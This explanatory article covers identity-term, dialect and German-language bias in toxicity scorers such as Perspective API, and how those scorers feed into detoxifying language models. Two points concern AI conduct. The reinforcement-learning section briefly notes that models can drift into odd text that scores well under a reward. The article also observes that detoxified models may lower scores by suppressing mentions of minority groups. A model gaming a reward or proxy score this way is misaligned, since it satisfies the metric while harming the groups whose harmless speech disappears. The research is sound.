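# Identity-term and dialect bias in toxicity scorers used to detoxify language models

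## What toxicity scorers are and how they are used to train language models

A toxicity scorer is a classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Website operators use scorers to moderate comments, and developers of language models use them to make their models write less abuse. Scorers often overestimate the toxicity of harmless text that names a minority group. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch, in *Automated moderation tool from Google*, ran 198 phrases in English, French and German through Perspective API, the scorer researchers have used most. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, while the same sentence with "French man" instead of "Black woman" scored 0.03.

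When a toxicity scorer wrongly flags a harmless comment on a news site, the comment waits for review or disappears. When a developer trains a language model to lower its toxicity score, the model can do so by writing fewer insults or by writing fewer sentences that mention Black women, and the score alone does not show which has happened. Two papers from 2021 reported signs of the second effect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found them in models that had been steered away from toxic text or trained further on non-toxic comments. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, found them in models trained on filtered data. In both cases the models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in African American English (AAE), the variety of English that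 many Black Americans speak.

Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "Black", "gay" and "Muslim". A false positive is a harmless text that a scorer marks as toxic. Suppression means that a model becomes less able or less likely to write harmless text about a group or in a dialect.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit within Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scored text sent to it by other programs. By February 2021, it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

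Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and a few other attributes separately, but most research on language models uses only the toxicity score.

To build the scorer, Jigsaw had people label online comments and trained a neural network to predict the labels. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the comments came from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites, and the scorer's AUC is 0.97. This means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. That is an average over all comments, so the scorer can still make large errors on the small share that mention a particular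 group.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to annotators let them mark a comment for either reason alone. The scorer also rates each text by itself, with no information about who is speaking or to whom. A reclaimed slur used between friends therefore gets the same score as the same slur used as an insult if the wording is identical.

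The score is the probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of severity. Welbl and colleagues explain that a text scored 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.5; the classifier only assigns it a higher probability of being toxic. A mild insult that every reader would call rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them would miss. On this reading, the 0.32 for the Black woman's sentence predicts that about one reader in three would find it toxic, which is a bad prediction.

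Researchers disagree about how literally to take the probability. Gehman and colleagues accept it because Jigsaw calibrated the scores using isotonic regression, which fits them to observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a share unlike that of any real forum. Suppose that a score of 0.5 means exactly a 50% chance of toxicity on the balanced set, and that a forum has the same kinds of toxic and harmless comments but only 5% toxic ones. By Bayes' rule, a comment that scores 0.5 in that forum has a 5% chance of being toxic. This objection doesn't affect how the scores rank texts, but it means that a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 may not correspond to a 50% chance of toxicity.

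The phrase "likely to find it toxic" also obscures how much readers disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Machine-written text is also harder to score, because Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments written by people. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, three authors judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. They agreed with it on 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

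Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the toxicity scorer Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Google's *GLaM* (2021), for instance, measures a language model's toxicity with Perspective scores for 25 continuations of each of 10,000 prompts. Vasserman also warned that harassment so often accompanies identity terms online that a developer who removes too much toxic text may end up with a model that cannot talk about identities. She said Jigsaw responded by adding harmless examples of those terms to the scorer's own training data.

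Jigsaw's Perspective service ends on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with switching to another. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that later researchers can still compare against them.

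### The Civil Comments data

Jigsaw's influence outlasts the service because many open scorers were trained on data that Jigsaw published. The most important collection is Civil Comments, named after a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and released about two million public comments (Sketch Engine, *Toxicity Corpus*). The comments come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017. Jigsaw paid for human annotation, with up to ten annotators for most comments, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw introduced the dataset in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) to measure bias, so 450,000 of the comments are also labeled for the identities they mention.

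The toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained a scorer to predict this fraction. Xu and colleagues discarded every comment that between 10% and 50% of annotators had marked as toxic, so their scorer was not trained on many of the disputed cases. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, uses data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.

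### Where a score can enter

Detoxification is any method that makes a language model write toxic text less often, and the base model is the model before detoxification. Detoxification can use a toxicity score at four points.

Developers first use scorers to filter the training data, scoring every document and dropping those above a threshold before training begins. Welbl and colleagues did this with Perspective on C4, a large collection of web text, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. All three thresholds would remove a document that scored 0.32, like AlgorithmWatch's sentence, and keep one that scored 0.03. Only 0.6% of the documents score 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter removes 78% of them all, so most of what it removes is text that the scorer rates as probably harmless.

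Developers can also continue training a finished base model on text labeled non-toxic. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and web documents, calling it domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), and Xu and colleagues used non-toxic comments from Civil Comments. The method relies on forgetting, because a network trained for long enough on one kind of text gets somewhat worse at modeling other kinds. The model may therefore also get worse at modeling harmless text that was wrongly labeled toxic and excluded from training. In a variant called attribute conditioning, developers put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker in front of each training document and later put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.

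Steering intervenes while the base model generates text, without changing its parameters. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called PPLM, which attaches a small classifier to the model's hidden activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes the next token (a word or a piece of one). Before each token, PPLM calculates which direction to move the activations to lower the classifier's toxicity score. It shifts them slightly in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then samples the token. Another term in the calculation keeps the prediction close to the unmodified model's.

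GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, does the steering with a second, smaller language model that can predict the next token under the label "toxic" or under the label "non-toxic". A comparison of the two predictions gives, for each candidate token $x_t$, the probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues that way. The large model's probabilities then change as follows, where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far:

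$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(\text{non-toxic} \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets how strongly the small model influences word choice, and its default value is 30. Suppose the large model assigns two words equal probability, and the small model estimates the chance of a non-toxic text at 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With $\omega = 1$, the first word becomes 1.5 times as likely as the second. With $\omega = 30$, it becomes about 190,000 times as likely, so even a modest overestimate of an identity term's toxicity almost eliminates the term from the output.

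A cruder method lets the model write several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest score. Xu and colleagues drew ten samples each time, while Welbl and colleagues drew up to four and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. Other methods adjust the probabilities of individual words. A blocklist sets the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero and uses no scorer. Vocabulary shifting raises the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text. DExperts combines the base model with an "expert" model trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text, and favours tokens that are likely under the expert but not the anti-expert.

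Reinforcement learning, finally, makes the score part of the training goal. Here the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning its probabilities over possible texts, and training pushes it to raise a number, the reward, which is often one minus the toxicity score. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, had a small GPT-2 continue a prompt and gave the finished text a reward from a scorer that they had trained on Civil Comments. If the text earned more than the continuation that the model got by always taking its most likely next token, the training step made that text more probable; if it earned less, the step made it less probable. Left unchecked, such training can drift into strange text that happens to score well. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base model. In its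 general form, training maximises

$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base model})$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the base model's, averaged over texts that the policy writes. A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the policy more. The best policy under this goal is a reweighted version of the base model. Faal and colleagues call their scorer a reward model, a term that now usually means a network trained on human preferences to assign a reward to a prompt and a response.

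Where the score is used affects how lasting the damage is. PPLM and GeDi don't change the base model's parameters, so switching them off restores its original behavior. After data filtering, further training or reinforcement learning, any suppression is in the parameters. The best-known experiments on this subject, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, did not use reinforcement learning, so they provide only indirect evidence about its effects.

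### How researchers measure toxicity and its side effects

Most of these experiments report results on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 prompts. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic. A model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every continuation.

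Two numbers summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. With $t$ for the toxicity score, $c_{p,i}$ for the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $N$ for the number of prompts:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \max_{i \le 25} t(c_{p,i})$$

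$$\text{probability of toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i \le 25} t(c_{p,i}) \ge 0.5\right]$$

For GPT-2 the two figures were 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones.

Both are worst-case measures, so they look alarming. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, the probability of toxicity over 25 continuations would be 53%. Comparing two models therefore requires the same number of continuations from each. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual benchmark, keeps both measures but uses ten continuations, and adds a plain average of the scores. Comparisons also require the same version of the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other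 way.

Neither measure can reveal suppression. A model that stops mentioning gay people will avoid some false positives, and its figures will improve just as they would if it had stopped writing insults. To detect the difference, researchers turn to measures that need no toxicity scorer. The usual one is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text that someone else has written. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

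$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$. The base model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 per token on C4, hence a perplexity of about 11: on average it was as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among 11 tokens. The loss gap is the rise in loss on a set of texts after detoxification, compared with the base model. A gap of 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher. If the gap is larger for harmless text about Muslims than for other harmless text, detoxification has cost the model more on that subject. Perplexity has a blind spot of its own, in that it does not register a filter that picks among finished outputs, and Xu and colleagues report none for that method.

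The same comparison works for dialects. Authors also call AAE African American Language (AAL) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They compare it with mainstream English, which they call White-Aligned, White Mainstream or Standard American English. Xu and colleagues paired AAE tweets with mainstream English equivalents, so the two sets have roughly the same content. Welbl and colleagues used separate collections of tweets for the two dialects, so the tweets may differ in subject as well as in grammar and spelling.

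## Audits: which harmless text toxicity scorers flag, and why

To audit a toxicity scorer, researchers give it text that they know or believe to be harmless and see how often it returns a high score. Some write the test sentences themselves and change only the identity term from one sentence to the next. Others collect real comments or tweets and rely on people's judgement of which are toxic. These audits don't involve a language model, so the results apply most directly to comment moderation. But a developer who uses the same scorer to filter data, steer a model or compute a reward starts with the same errors.

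### Identity terms

In an early audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw investigated why their classifier gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. They had trained the classifier, a convolutional neural network, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic.

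They listed 51 identity terms and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments. The table gives the 13 terms for which they published figures. The last column shows the frequency in toxic comments divided by the frequency in all comments, and rounding makes this ratio rough for the rarest terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
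|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
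| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a comment containing a term is toxic equals this ratio times the overall share of toxic comments. That share was 9.6% in the held-out test set, so we would expect about 58% of the comments with "gay" to be toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count of 868 comments in the dataset that contain the word, of which 57.4% are toxic. A classifier that used only the presence of "gay" would therefore be right more often than wrong if it labeled these comments toxic. The same calculation for "black" gives 11%, only slightly above the overall share.

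A neural network can also learn from the words around an identity term. But Dixon and colleagues point out that when too few harmless examples contain the term, the network makes almost no additional errors in training if it ignores those surrounding words.

To measure the resulting bias, they wrote sentence templates and filled each one with every identity term. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all ⟨identity⟩". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same templates, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves.

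They then changed the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average for the dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. Nobody labeled these passages individually, but in a check of 1,000 of them 99.5% were harmless. A control version of the classifier got 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times and summed up the bias as

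$$\sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

where FPR is the share of all harmless template sentences that the classifier flags and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the same share for sentences with the term $t$. The sum was 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the version with the additional harmless examples. For 51 terms and a single model the sum cannot exceed 51, so these figures presumably add up the ten runs. On that reading, a term's false positive rate was on average about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and about 10 points away after it. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed almost the same, at 0.960 before and 0.959 after.

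The control version had just as much additional text and did not improve, so the improvement came from adding harmless sentences that contained the identity terms. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused part of the bias. About 70% of the measured gap remained.

### Measures that do not depend on a cut-off

A false positive rate depends on the cut-off score at which a website or developer acts. Dixon and colleagues also proposed pinned AUC, a measure that needs no cut-off. It is the AUC on a mixture of comments about a group and an equal number from the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a follow-up by the same team, reports that the measure fails when groups differ in their share of toxic comments, which in real data they usually do. If most comments about a group are toxic, the mixture contains few of the harmless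 ones that a biased scorer would rank too high, so the AUC stays high.

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with several measures that keep toxic and harmless comments apart. The "background" is all the comments that do not mention the group, and "positive" means toxic. Each AUC still pits a toxic comment against a harmless one, but the two come from different places:

- Subgroup AUC takes both from comments that mention the group.
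- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value means false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value means missed abuse.

Another measure, the negative average equality gap, compares harmless comments with harmless comments. It is

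$$\tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{harmless background comment outscores harmless group comment})$$

and it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0 neither kind of comment tends to score higher, and at 0.5 every harmless comment about the group outscores every other harmless comment.

Suppose that a scorer rates twelve comments as follows.

| Comments | Toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
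| Background, toxic | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| About gay people, harmless | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 |
| About gay people, toxic | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the comments about gay people, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. The BPSN AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about gay people. The toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. The negative average equality gap is 0.5, the maximum. No single cut-off separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones. A moderator using a cut-off of 0.5 would remove two of the three harmless comments about gay people. Raising it to 0.78 would keep all three, but the moderator would then miss two of the three toxic background comments.

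Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity scorer. Jigsaw had built version 6 using the method of Dixon and colleagues. On the template sentences, version 1 had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", which is worse than chance. A harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In version 6, the AUC rose to 0.91. It also rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

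The equality gaps improved much less. For "gay", the negative gap went from 0.48 to 0.47, so in version 6 a harmless sentence with that word still outscored other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. For "black", the BPSN AUC was close to 1.0 in both versions, but the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.32. A moderator who removes comments scoring above 0.7 may never notice such a shift among low scores. It matters more to a developer who filters web text at 0.05, as Welbl and colleagues did, or who uses one minus the score as a reward, because a difference between two low scores can then change the outcome.

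Template sentences are short and simple, so Borkan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Civil Comments. Human raters labeled the identities in that dataset, so the comparison included comments about "same-sex marriage" that contain none of the usual terms. The scorers did worse on these real comments than on the templates. For comments of under 100 characters about gay and lesbian people, version 1 gave harmless and toxic comments almost the same range of scores. Version 6 improved on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless examples, but hardly improved overall. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

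There is less evidence on disability. Dixon and colleagues included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" in their list, and Borkan and colleagues let raters mark four kinds of disability, but neither paper discusses the results for disability separately.

Templates also leave out much of what members of a group write. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study of drag queens' tweets by Dias Oliva and colleagues as part of the evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. A drag queen may greet a friend with a mock insult, and templates about "a gay person" don't test how the scorer treats such a greeting.

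### Dialect

A text can also get a high score without naming any group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in mainstream English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. It gave "What's up, bro!" a score of 0.07 and an AAE greeting with a reclaimed form of the n-word a score of 0.90. AAE speakers consider both high-scoring sentences inoffensive.

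Sap and colleagues then used two larger collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. The Davidson corpus (2017) has 24,783 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The Founta corpus (2018) has 99,996 tweets labeled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". For each corpus, they trained a neural network on most of the tweets and tested it on the rest.

The network trained on the Davidson corpus classified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive mainstream tweets. When trained on the Founta corpus, it wrongly classified 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of mainstream ones. The Founta figures are more reliable. The 46.3% is based on few tweets, because 77% of the Davidson corpus is labeled "offensive", and some of the remaining tweets are not harmless, because they are labeled "hate speech".

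Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. On the Davidson corpus, the network classified 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly but only 87.5% of mainstream tweets, because annotators had marked so many of the AAE tweets as offensive that predicting "offensive" was usually correct.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested these two corpora and three others: one on harassment by Golbeck and colleagues, one on racism and sexism by Waseem and Hovy, and a related one by Waseem alone. They trained a simple classifier on each corpus, a logistic regression on words and short phrases, because they expected any bias to come from the data and not from the type of classifier. They then ran the classifiers on repeated samples of new tweets, drawn from 1.1 million by users who mostly write AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly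 write mainstream English.

| Training corpus | Predicted label | AAE tweets | Mainstream tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
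| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

Nobody had labeled the new tweets, so these percentages are not false positive rates. They show bias only if tweets in the two dialects are about equally likely to be abusive, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state for their own similar test. Davidson and colleagues tried to rely less on this assumption by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. The n-word in its reclaimed spelling appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the mainstream ones, so word frequencies alone could produce part of the gap. With the word held constant, the gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

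### What inferred dialect can show

Both teams estimated Twitter users' dialects with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. It uses the locations of tweets in the United States and Census figures on race and ethnicity to identify words typical of places with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. For a new tweet, the model estimates what share of the language belongs to each group. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE when the estimate exceeded 80%. Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and required at least 80%.

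The AAE estimate and the toxicity label both depend on a tweet's words. A swearword that is more common in AAE tweets raises both, so they will correlate even if no scorer reacts to the grammar or spelling of AAE. Sap and colleagues checked for this by removing the tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time, and recomputing the correlations. Without the tweets containing reclaimed spellings of the n-word, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" in the Founta corpus fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive", originally 0.36, did not depend on any single word. It could still depend on several swearwords together, which this check would not reveal.

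The 80% cut-off also selects the tweets most strongly marked as AAE. To test for bias without the cut-off, Sap and colleagues used tweets from 374 African American and 3,184 white people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% average probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. For tweets sorted by inferred dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The ratio was smaller for stated race (1.5) than for inferred dialect (2.1), as one would expect, since African Americans also write many tweets in mainstream English.

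Random tweets provide only weak evidence of dialect bias in Perspective itself. Sap and colleagues found that its December 2018 scores correlated with the AAE estimate at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled corpora, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. The collectors of both corpora had picked many of the tweets for containing words from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. Most random tweets contain nothing that a scorer would flag in either dialect, which keeps the correlation low even if the errors on the remaining tweets are serious.

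An audit can separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter only by comparing paired sentences that differ in dialect but have the same meaning. Sap and colleagues give two such pairs for Perspective, which are enough to show that large errors occur but not how often. Together, the dialect audits give good evidence that scorers penalise words common in AAE, but much less evidence about whether they penalise its grammar.

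### Sampling and annotation as causes

The audits point to two ways scorers come to associate harmless text with toxicity. One is sampling. Abusive people often target gay people, so the word "gay" appears in many toxic comments, and the training data contain too few harmless uses to balance them. The scorer will learn that the word predicts toxicity even if every label is correct. The other is annotation. Raters who don't know AAE may take a friendly tweet for an insult, and the scorer then learns their mistake from the labels.

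The experiment by Dixon and colleagues is direct evidence that sampling contributes to bias against identity terms, because they changed only the mix of training examples. Counts of toxic comments are less conclusive. In Civil Comments, raters marked 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those about gay and lesbian people and 21% of those about transgender people. The difference may come partly from real abuse and partly from raters' mistakes.

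Sampling affects the dialect results too. The Davidson corpus came from a Twitter search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, some of which AAE speakers use harmlessly. AAE tweets were therefore likely to enter the corpus because they contained a suspicious word, while ordinary AAE tweets stayed out. The Waseem and Hovy corpus is an extreme case, in which one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) sorted the Founta tweets into topics by their vocabulary. Two topics were especially common among tweets labeled "abusive", and one of these was strongly associated with AAE, which either cause could explain.

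To test annotation separately, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets from the two corpora under each of three conditions, with different workers every time. In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition they also saw its likely dialect, and in the race condition they also saw its author's likely race. The workers said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

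| Share answering "yes" for AAE tweets | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Sap and colleagues compared average answers, counting "maybe" as half a "yes", and found that every reduction was statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so what the workers were told about the author changed the labels.

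However, the experiment probably doesn't isolate unfamiliarity with AAE. Workers in the dialect and race conditions also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some of the effect may come from following this instruction. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of them were white. Without the dialect information, workers thought 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend someone, and knowing the dialect lowered that share by only about nine percentage points.

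If the bias comes from sampling, a developer can add harmless sentences with the affected words, as Dixon and colleagues did. But adding AAE tweets will not correct bias from annotation as long as the same raters label them.

Annotation errors also distort the audits. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 30 of 100 harmless AAE tweets as offensive, and a scorer flags those 30 and 10 others. The scorer's actual false positive rate is 40%. An audit based on the annotators' labels would count only the 70 tweets marked harmless, 10 of which were flagged, and give a rate of 14%. The false positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured on the two corpora may be too low for this reason.

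Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were or how they worked, so outside researchers can measure the scorer's disparities but cannot tell how much each cause contributes to them.

### German text and current moderation tools

Perspective's errors with German are different because they affect a whole language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries in *Toxic Bias* (2023; final version 2025). The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries.

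To test whether German speakers write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that the drop didn't come from the translation software toning down insults. Translating Italian tweets into both German and English gave results similar to those for the German originals. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which should contain hardly any insults, also scored higher in German than in English.

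A moderator using a cut-off of 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across possible cut-offs, the median excess was 430%. A filter at 0.1, one of the values that Welbl and colleagues used on C4, would remove more than half of the German vaccine tweets but fewer than half of the same tweets in English.

Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between German and English scores grows with the German score (correlation 0.9), and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. This conclusion is weaker than their other results because the gap is the German score minus an English score that is usually close to zero, so it would grow with the German score even if the bias were no worse for more toxic tweets.

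A few exact values account for more than 10% of all German scores, creating sharp peaks in the distribution, while other languages have smooth distributions. Neither abuse of a group nor raters' ignorance of a dialect obviously explains the German scores. German tweets without umlauts show the same peaks, so umlauts are not the cause, and the researchers found no particular words that explain the peaks. They suspect a fault in the model, which they could not inspect.

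Hartmann and colleagues collect more recent evidence that scorers both flag harmless text and miss abuse. Perspective labels counterspeech, in which people answer or condemn hate, as hateful. A 2025 audit, also led by Hartmann, found that the scorer misses implicit hate speech and detects too little hate aimed at marginalised groups. In another study they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. One would expect these errors from a scorer that relies on individual words, because it overrates harmless text that contains a suspicious word and underrates abuse that contains none.

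The tools that might replace Perspective have not clearly solved the problem. According to its documentation, Detoxify, the open alternative trained on Jigsaw's data, treats profanity as toxic whatever its tone or intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service uses 13 fixed categories, and its model may change because developers call it by a name that always points to the latest version. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy. A developer can state in the policy that reclaimed slurs are acceptable, which Perspective never allowed. But the result then depends on who writes the policy, and Hartmann and colleagues note that developers rarely track its versions carefully.

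### Why audits are hard to repeat

An audit of a commercial scorer describes the version running when the audit was done. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, gave users no way to keep an old version. It announced some changes in an online group but said it could not announce them all. The dialect scores that Sap and colleagues collected in December 2018 and the German scores from 2022 and 2023 therefore come from scorers that may differ in unknown ways.

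In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and about 10,000 prompts previously scored as toxic came out as non-toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that scored in the top quarter of the scale in 2020, only 5,228 still did, although the sentences themselves had not changed.

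They also rescored texts from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been running for about six months and had tested 37 language models. HELM gives each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reports the share of continuations that Perspective rates as toxic. It had scored each model's texts when the model joined the benchmark, so the published table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring all the texts changed the toxic share for 13 models and the rank for 24, since a model's rank could change when only other models' shares did. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

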